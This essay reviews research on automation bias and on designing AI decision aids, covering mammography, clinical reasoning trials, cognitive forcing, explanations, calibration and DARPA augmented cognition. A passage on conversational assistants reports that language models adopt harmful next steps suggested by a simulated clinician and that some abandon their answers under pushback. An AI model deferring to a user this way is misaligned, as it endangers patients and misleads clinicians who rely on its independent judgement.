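In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
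|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The table doesn't show how they would have rated those mammograms without any suggestion, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the bad advice.

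The experiment also encouraged radiologists to trust the suggestions more than they deserved. The first ten were all correct, which would happen only about 3% of the time with a source that is right 70% of the time, as this one was over the last 40 cases. Radiologists who concluded from those ten that the AI was very good were reasoning sensibly. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but it doesn't show how many cancers a screening clinic's staff would miss.

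Experience made a bigger difference in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The difference from the mammography result may be due to chance, since there were so few readers, or to the task.

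An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the English breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI product. In the 14 cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

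On the cancers the AI missed, readers also made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about two fewer per minute. This is consistent with a less thorough search, although such a small change may not explain the whole fall in sensitivity.

In another 14 cases, the AI marked something suspicious in a woman who had no cancer. Unexpectedly, readers correctly cleared more of these cases with AI (39%) than without it (21%). Perhaps these cases looked suspicious to people too, and a mark gave readers a specific place to examine and dismiss. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) notes limitations of the study, including its use of a single AI product and of readers with little experience of working with AI.

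The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, because Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many that it would miss. The fall from 71% to 39% applies only to the 14 it missed. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers in total with AI support. A clinic can benefit from AI overall while its radiologists become worse at finding the cancers that the AI fails to mark.

### Language models and cognitive surrender

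Radiologists can at least look again at a marked spot. A language model's mistake may be one wrong step in a plausible argument, and the doctor has to reason through the case again to find it.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions whenever they wanted. For one group, the researchers put serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The course did not fully protect physicians from the effect of these errors, but it might still have helped. The trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

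In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

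In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by about 15 points when it was wrong, compared with having no AI. People who used the chatbot were also more confident, even though it was often wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure and when people received both feedback and payment for right answers.

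If those two effects stayed the same at any level of chatbot accuracy, access would raise average scores as long as the chatbot was right on more than 38% of puzzles, since 0.38 × 25 is about 0.62 × 15. Current chatbots do far better than that on short puzzles, so the people who "surrendered" were following a policy that would usually work well outside the experiment.

### Is it a mistake to follow a better source?

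Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases, an AI is right in 95%, and the doctor cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The doctor's best policy is to accept every answer. This will produce 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and an investigator could describe each one as automation bias. Hindsight will make the errors look easier to avoid than they were. But a doctor who tried to avoid them by sometimes overruling the AI would make more errors in total.

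In some real tasks, the AI may be the better source. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* describes research on 175,000 women in the English health service, in which AI found more cancers than human readers and raised fewer false alarms. People also accept advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Few people would want a family doctor to repeat every specialist's examination in case the specialist was wrong.

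Skitka's students, however, had gauges on the same screen as the aid, and they knew the gauges were always right. They could check one at a glance. When they followed an instruction that a gauge contradicted, they were deferring to the less reliable source. A nurse does the same by accepting a low risk score for a patient who has become confused since the morning, if the AI has no record of the confusion.

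The psychologist Paul Meehl called such situations "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Campagner and colleagues include such cases in their mathematical account of how a person can contribute when the AI is more accurate. These cases are uncommon by definition, and people who look for them everywhere will think they have found more than there are.

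Deference also causes trouble when other people think a check has taken place. If two signatures on a report are supposed to mean two independent opinions, a second reader who copies the AI removes a protection the patient relies on. A reader who always agrees with the AI also won't notice if it gets worse. Hall quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that experienced radiologists used to a good AI may overlook changes in its performance after an update to its software or to the mammography machine.

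Accepting a wrong answer from an AI is not always a mistake in judgement. Whether it is one depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the person had, or could easily have obtained, information the AI lacked. Researchers who count only the wrong answers people accepted will exaggerate the problem, because they leave out the right answers people accepted for the same reason.

### Rejecting good advice

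Disuse attracts less attention than automation bias, but it can cause as many errors. The radiologists in the knee study accepted only 16% of the AI advice that would have corrected them. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists miscategorized almost a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right.

People may also treat an AI's mistakes differently from a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who gave a second opinion after an AI with those who did so after another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. But the second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), mainly because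 the AI raised more false alarms.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a system that seems accurate can produce many of them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ward patients have sepsis, and that an AI detects 90% of them and clears 90% of the others. It will raise 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one alert in six is right. Nurses who learn to ignore the alerts are responding to what they see, but they will also ignore most of the alerts for the 18 patients who need treatment. The hospital should raise the threshold for an alert or make the required response less disruptive, because telling nurses to trust the AI more would not help much.

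Bad experiences with one product may also affect trust in the next. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* cites a senior radiologist who advised the study and said that many radiologists had bad experiences with older detection software and might be prejudiced against AI. A hospital that introduces a much better system may have to show staff evidence from their own cases that it is better.

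### Training, accountability and incentives

Telling people to check is a weak remedy. In her experiment with pairs, Skitka also tried three kinds of training. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. The groups averaged 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 errors of commission out of a possible six. Only the third group did clearly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

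None of the training reduced errors of omission. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas to catch an event the aid has missed, they have to keep watching all the gauges, which is the work the aid was supposed to save them. Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can lead organisations to the wrong solution, because it suggests a fault that training will correct when several mechanisms may be involved.

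Practice with failures is probably more useful than a lecture about them. People in the 1993 experiment stayed more alert when the routine's reliability varied, and Wickens has suggested training people to expect the unexpected. It is hard to choose how many failures to include. If 30% of the AI's answers are wrong in training but only 5% are wrong on the ward, staff may learn to overrule it too often. Trainers can show staff a concentrated set of failures, but should also tell them the real error rate and which kinds of case account for most of the errors.

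According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch recommends teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more conscientious already, in which case a new policy would not produce the same effect in others.

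Accountability can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Sánchez points out that a doctor might be liable both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice. If a hospital punishes only the first, its doctors have a reason to overrule the AI too often, and if it punishes only the second, they have a reason to accept everything. Sánchez supports a fairer rule, which asks doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than that the AI made it. Writing a reason for every routine case would take a lot of time, so a hospital might require this only for disagreements and high-risk decisions.

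Rewards and feedback probably help a little. Payment and feedback improved results in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but wrong answers from the chatbot still misled people. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were more motivated or received false information about their own errors. The researchers chose believable false error rates and did not test whether people would accept more exaggerated ones. A hospital should not lie to its staff, but it could use cases with known outcomes, or errors planted as a test, to tell them how many of the AI's errors they had missed.

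All these remedies rely on people paying more attention while the rest of their work stays the same. Since people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do, a hospital could instead set aside time for checking the riskiest cases, away from phones and other patients. It could also change the screen so that clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI's answer.

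## Presenting AI advice so that people still judge it

A clinician who commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy it, but may then defend a mistake that the AI would have corrected. Most choices about how to present advice involve a similar trade-off, because designs that help people reject wrong advice often make them reject more of the correct advice too.

### Who answers first

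People's judgements tend to stay close to the first opinion or number they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring with AI summaries of customer reviews. In the experiment, 278 people judged four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, that a friend had asked them to buy. They read either the summary or the reviews first, then the other. The researchers reversed the opinion in some summaries to contradict the reviews.

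People's opinions were anchored by whichever they read first, the reviews or the AI summary. Reviews could still shift an opinion formed from a summary, but a summary could not shift one formed from reviews. People said they found the reviews more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. An employer therefore can't rely on asking staff whether AI summaries sway them. If it wants staff to judge a file for themselves, it should show them the documents before the summary, even though they will spend longer reading.

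However, answering before seeing the AI's analysis does not always lead to better decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the 2026 version of the diagnosis trial described earlier. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher than those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. But they scored 8.9% better (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians, so anchoring on its answer usually helped them, but seeing a less accurate AI's analysis first could have done harm.

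The AI may also have performed worse when it went second, because it could see the clinicians' answers. In a sample of these cases, its analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. The trial therefore didn't test the better version of having the clinician answer first, in which the AI never sees the clinician's recorded answer.

Recording an answer also lets the hospital see how well its staff judge cases before they get help. The main drawbacks are the time it takes and what Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring, in which people stick to their own wrong answer when the AI is right, as the radiologists in the knee study often did.

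### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Doctors used similar steps before AI, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation the AI gives and instead form a general rule about whether to follow its advice.

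In the experiment, 199 people saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph, so a careful person had a chance of noticing the mistake.

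Some people worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One version of this display added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three cognitive forcing designs gave the same explanation but delayed it:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
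- **Update:** people answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
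| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole answer right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without AI. None of the three forcing designs was clearly better than the others.

Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. That 5-point loss could be due to chance, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss offset most of the 19-point gain on its wrong answers.

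People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to catch the most AI mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that picks the design users prefer may therefore pick the one with which they catch the fewest mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% in the high group. The rise in the low group, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the groups, but the evidence is mixed, because both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). People in the high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

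Leaving out part of the explanation is a gentler way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, perhaps because people had to work out the rest themselves.

### Explanations people can check

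The pooled experiments give conflicting results on whether explanations help, partly because an explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review.

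On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For example, highlighting the praise at the start of a review may persuade a reader to stop before reaching the disappointment at the end.

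On the book reviews, however, most people could already see the AI's mistakes, and explanations raised their accuracy on those mistakes by about 5 points compared with showing confidence alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful only if it helps the person verify the answer, which fits this result. If an AI says that a contract allows 30 days' notice and highlights the clause, a lawyer can check it in seconds, but if it says that a borrower is risky because of "income instability", the loan officer still has to investigate.

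*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking AI advice against the benefit. Its experiments found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but this trade-off suggests that they fail when they don't make checking sufficiently easier. A buyer could test this by giving staff ten wrong AI answers and timing how long they take to find the errors with and without the explanation.

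Step-by-step reasoning from a language model sometimes helps people judge its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, some with help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning could compare each step with the scan and with what they knew. They scored 12.2 points higher than radiologists without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw GPT-4's ordinary answer.

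But GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave an ordinary answer. When it listed five possibilities, its first choice was right in 13. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better answers rather than better explanations.

Listing sources also makes an answer easier to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, cites an earlier experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. A source is most useful when its link opens at the relevant passage, since few people will search a 40-page report to check one sentence.

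### Saying how sure the AI is

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the AI is right, so that about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are correct. Language models and other neural networks often produce poorly calibrated scores, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's scores using cases with known answers. Showing the corrected scores worked about as well as showing explanations, and a score takes less time to read. A buyer should ask for a table that compares the scores with actual accuracy on local cases.

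Words such as "likely" can be too vague to use well. The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people AI advice that a person in an image was "more likely" over or under 21. Suppose a shop assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a customer is over 21, which is odds of 2 to 3, and the AI says "more likely over 21":

new odds = old odds × (how often the AI says this about adults / how often it says this about minors)

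If the AI gives this advice four times as often about adults, the chance rises to 73%. If it gives the advice only one and a half times as often, the chance rises to 50%. The wording is the same in both cases, so the assistant can't know how far to change the estimate. The researchers conclude that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength. They suggest testing calibrated probabilities next, but their experiment doesn't show that these would work better.

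A language model's answer may also sound just as confident when the model would answer differently on another run. A hospital can check by running the question several times. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran each case 20 times on each model after a simulated clinician had proposed some harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that experts judged could cause death. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this to 5.3%. An assistant could reserve "I recommend" for suggestions that recur this often. This won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and it takes more computing.

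Designers can also show uncertainty only when it is high, so that people don't learn to ignore it, but the results so far are disappointing. When Buçinca and colleagues showed confidence only for doubtful suggestions, people did no better than with an explanation alone. Bansal and colleagues gave people an argument for the alternative answer when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. People who know that an answer may be wrong still don't know which answer is right, so a low confidence score should come with something they can do about it, such as the list of useful missing tests in SepsisLab.

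### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a bigger change. Most decision aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. With what Miller calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which possibilities to consider, and the AI gives evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any. For example, a nurse might ask about infection, bleeding and a drug reaction, and see which of the patient's readings support or count against each.

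In the first experiments, reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with recommendations. They relied less on the AI's wrong answers but rejected slightly more of its right ones.

A later test was less favourable. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people puzzles in which they had to decide whether 16 words contained a particular theme. They had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who got only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

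Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in how much evidence people required before saying yes. They measured this threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is how often people say yes when the theme is present, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't. Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A c of zero means no leaning towards yes or no, and a higher c means the person needs more evidence to say yes. Recommendations lowered c by about 0.2, or by 0.34 when they came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. Evidence without a recommendation made no clear difference. People who knew more about the puzzles solved them better, but this knowledge had no effect on c.

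A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. The baseline in this experiment was very cautious, with a threshold (c) of about 1.16. For someone with a moderate ability to spot themes, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 32% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%. The extra false alarms could be serious in a criminal investigation, but in screening for sepsis the extra hits would probably justify them. A hospital should decide which kind of error it would rather accept and then check whether the display moves staff in that direction.

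Evaluative AI also takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Evaluative AI suits decisions in which several possibilities are plausible and the person has information to add. A ranked list of diagnoses differs from this approach because the person still starts from the AI's top-ranked diagnosis. In the radiology experiment, such a list had no clear benefit.

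### How an assistant should behave in conversation

In a conversation, the user's words become part of what the AI analyses. Lopez and colleagues tested this with 61 published medical cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. They gave each model the case alone, then with notes from a simulated clinician.

When the notes included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the notes left it out, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. This drop depended heavily on the model. It was 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o, while the best configuration of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop. The notes influenced the models even though the models had been instructed to do their own analysis.

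An assistant should ask for the user's view, because the user may know something that isn't in the record. The software can ask for it first, have the model analyse the facts without it, and then compare the two. If the user's view has to go into the same conversation, it helps to include how sure the user is, for example by writing "I think it's pneumonia, but I'm not sure" rather than "It's pneumonia, isn't it?" In tests on three of the models, stating that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to bad notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

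The models also differed when the simulated clinician argued with them. Some changed their answers easily, and others kept theirs even when the clinician was right. An assistant should change its answer when it gets a new fact or a better argument, but not when the user only repeats an opinion. When it disagrees, it should say what the disagreement depends on, for example, "I think this is less likely because the patient has no fever. Has anyone given paracetamol?" The user can then answer a factual question instead of arguing about who is right.

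The assistant should also mark which facts it has read, which it has inferred, and which came from the user. Otherwise a doctor may mistake their own guess, repeated by the assistant, for independent support. Everett and colleagues' trial used a table that showed whether each diagnosis came from the clinician, the AI or both. But the AI left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where it answered after the clinician, so it would be safer to build the table into the software than to request it in a prompt.

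Users' enthusiasm is a poor measure of whether a way of presenting AI advice works. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed how much they gave. The decision was a question of values with no right answer, so the result may not apply to a diagnosis.

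### One loan on two screens

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for a £12,000 loan. His income fell by 40% last spring. An AI estimates a 14% chance that he won't repay, and the bank normally refuses loans when that chance is above 10%. His file also contains a hospital letter, which the AI has not read, saying that he broke his wrist and couldn't work for three months. His income has since recovered.

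Screen A opens with "Decline: high risk" in red and a fluent paragraph about unstable income. The loan officer can accept the recommendation with one click but has to write a reason to overrule it.

**Screen B** first shows the file. The officer chooses "lend", "decline" or "need more information" and enters the main reason in a few words. The screen then shows that 14 in 100 similar applicants did not repay, with the evidence on each side and links to the documents. It also shows that the AI has not read the hospital letter. If the officer and the AI disagree, the screen highlights the fact that matters most.

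| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely error when the AI is wrong | The officer declines without opening the letter | The officer overlooks the letter at the start and again in the list |
| Likely error when the AI is right | The officer overrules it occasionally | The officer likes the applicant and defends a bad first decision |
| Likely change over time | The officer stops opening files | The officer enters anything in order to see the AI's estimate |

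Screen B is better for the plumber, but may not be better for the bank's decisions overall. Suppose that officers using Screen A accept 95% of the AI's right answers and catch 20% of its wrong ones, while officers using Screen B accept 90% and catch 50%. If the AI is 80% accurate, Screen A leads to 800 right decisions in 1,000 and Screen B to 820. If the AI is 90% accurate, Screen A leads to 875 and Screen B to 860. At these rates, Screen B leads to more right decisions only if the AI is less than about 86% accurate.

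The bank would also find it hard to measure these rates, because its records show which loans went bad but not which refused applicants would have repaid. To find applicants it wrongly refused, it could have a second officer review a sample of refusals without seeing the AI's estimate, or lend to a few borderline applicants it would normally refuse.

### When friction is worth its cost

Some researchers want designers to add friction, meaning steps that slow people down and make them think. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that fluent AI answers discourage thinking, and propose several AI agents that openly disagree. They classified 1,223 research papers and found that most favoured frictionless designs, but this doesn't show whether friction leads to better decisions.

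The experimental results are more mixed. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, exploring evidence took about 20 seconds longer per decision than using a recommendation, which adds up to more than five hours over 1,000 decisions, with no clear gain in accuracy. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects held elsewhere, forcing would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong in more than about 21% of cases.

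Friction may also become less effective over time. The meal study took people about 15 minutes and the puzzle study about 35, so neither could show what happens after six months. An officer who has to give a reason 40 times a day will probably start reusing a stock phrase within a week. The bank could check for this by looking for identical reasons, or first answers entered too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

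A plain answer is best when the AI is clearly more accurate and the person has nothing to add, or when a mistake is easy to reverse. It may also be best when there is no time to think. Even Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In the earlier deferral example, the AI was right in 95% of its 500 most confident cases and 50% of its 200 least confident ones. If forcing had the same effects as in the meal experiment, it would lower accuracy by about 4 points in the confident cases and raise it by about 7 in the doubtful ones. A hospital could show the AI's answer immediately in the confident cases and ask staff to answer first in the doubtful ones. It should also ask them to answer first in a random sample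 of the confident cases, because otherwise staff might not notice if the AI started making more errors in those cases.

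## Adapting help to the user's mental state

The amount of effort a display should require depends on the user as well as the case. A nurse with one sick patient has time to record an opinion before seeing the AI's estimate, but a nurse with four may not. Augmented cognition aims to adjust the required effort automatically.

### The closed loop

An augmented cognition system repeats four steps:

1. **Sensors** record brain activity, pupil size, heartbeat, or behaviour such as mouse clicks.
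2. **A classifier** uses these signals to estimate the person's state, such as "high workload" or "low attention".
3. **A rule** determines when the help should change. For example, if workload is high and a message is not urgent, the system should hold the message.
4. **The change** takes effect. The system might delay messages, simplify the display or take over a task.

Engineers call this a closed loop because the sensors then detect how the change affected the person. On a ward, such a system might hold routine messages about discharge forms while a nurse treats a patient with sepsis, then deliver them afterwards. Regli, Tremoulet and colleagues point out in *Mitigation Strategy Design for Optimal Augmented Cognition Systems* that detecting a bad state is useful only if some corrective action can follow. If the nurse is overloaded because four patients need a doctor at once, holding messages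 will not help much.

One early measure of alertness, the engagement index, uses an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into slow rhythms (theta, 4 to 8 cycles a second), medium ones (alpha, 8 to 12) and faster ones (beta, 12 to 30), and compares their strength:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

If beta has a strength of 12 and the other two have 10 each, the index is 0.6. If the person gets drowsy, so that beta falls to 8 and the others rise to 12 each, the index drops to 0.33.

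### From the Pilot's Associate to DARPA

From the 1990s, researchers used this index in biocybernetic systems, which adjust a machine according to signals from the user's body. *Enabling Improved Performance through a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) cites experiments in which the index successfully controlled the automation in a tracking task and a vigilance task.

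Augmented cognition also grew out of the Pilot's Associate, a US military project of the 1980s to build software that would help a fighter pilot much as a capable colleague would. Miller and Dorneich (2006) report in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* that two companies each received about $40 million and had demonstrated full missions in simulators by 1991. The US Army's later version for helicopters cost nearly $80 million and went through more than 90 flight tests. These systems mostly inferred the pilot's intentions from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. They made little use of bodily signals, partly because the sensors of the time were not good enough.

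DARPA's augmented cognition programme concentrated on the sensors. It aimed to increase tenfold the amount of information a person could manage. The research began in 2001, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. The naval officer Dylan Schmorrow managed the programme's first three phases.

### Testing twenty gauges

The first phase ended with an experiment on whether sensors could detect changes in mental workload. In March 2003, 11 research groups spent four days testing 20 "gauges", each a sensor with software to interpret it. St. John, Kobus and Morrison (2003) describe the test in *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)*.

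Participants played the Warship Commander Task, a simplified game of naval air defence. They watched aircraft on a screen, decided which ones to warn and, if the rules allowed, attacked them. Each 15-minute scenario had 12 waves of aircraft. The researchers varied the workload by changing the number of aircraft in a wave (between 6 and 24) and the share that were potential threats (a third or two thirds), and by sometimes having participants remember spoken information as a second task.

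Eleven of the 20 gauges tracked at least one of these changes. If none of the gauges had worked, about three would have appeared to track a change by luck, since each had three chances to meet the usual 5% threshold, so most of the 11 were probably detecting something real.

The table shows how consistently the gauges worked across participants. Each percentage is the share of participants whose readings on a gauge correlated above 0.3 with the number of aircraft. The figures come from St. John, Kobus and colleagues' *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*.

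| What the gauges measured | Number of gauges | Share of participants, for each gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse clicks and pressure on the mouse | 2 | 100%, 100% |
| Continuous brain rhythms | 3 | 100%, 75%, 63% |
| Blood oxygen in the brain | 2 | 75%, 63% |
| Brain responses to particular events | 6 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 50%, 0%, 0% |
| Pupil size | 1 | 57% |
| Head and body posture | 3 | 43%, 14%, 14% |
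| Heartbeat and sweating | 3 | 17%, 0%, 0% |

The gauges based on heartbeat and sweating did worst, although scientists understood them best. Mistakes in the game had no serious consequences, so participants may have been busy without being stressed. These gauges might do better where mistakes matter, and St. John and colleagues recommended keeping them.

The mouse worked as well as the best brain sensors. This must be partly because more aircraft require more clicks, so the number of clicks reflects the amount of work rather than how hard the person finds it. But that may be enough to decide when a system should help, and most office workers already have a mouse.

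Judging by the percentages, most gauges were probably tested on only six to eight participants each. The test was also easier than use in a working system would be, because the researchers averaged the gauges' readings over a whole wave of aircraft and did not use them to trigger any help.

### A field test with the loop closed

Honeywell Laboratories, one of DARPA's contractors, built the Communications Scheduler, a system for soldiers on foot. *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006) describes a test of the system. Eight men with no military experience played the part of a platoon leader while walking around a field, each wearing an electrode cap and carrying a computer in a backpack.

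Each man listened to recorded radio messages and kept separate counts of the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported to him, ignoring counts meant for others. He also tracked three squads and ordered the right one forward when all were in position. Twice a minute, a handheld computer interrupted him with a sum. A fuller account, *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012), reports 8.7 messages a minute in busy periods and 3.8 in quiet ones.

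When the classifier detected high workload, the Scheduler sent low-priority messages to the handheld computer as text instead of playing them over the radio. Urgent messages still came by radio, after a louder tone than usual. Every man did the tasks both with and without the Scheduler.

| Busy periods | Without the Scheduler | With the Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct counts | 67.4% | 95.7% |
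| Correct squad sent forward | 68.2% | 95.8% |
| Time to respond to a sum | 8.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Correct answers about low-priority messages | 30% | 0% |

The improvements in counting and directing squads were statistically significant, but the faster response to sums could be due to chance. The men also found the busy periods less demanding with the Scheduler. In quiet periods, it made no clear difference to counting or directing squads.

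The trade-off for these gains was that the men lost track of everything in the low-priority messages. A recording fault left answers from only five men, but none of the five answered any question about these messages correctly with the Scheduler on. They had not yet read the deferred texts when the researchers questioned them, so they might have caught up later.

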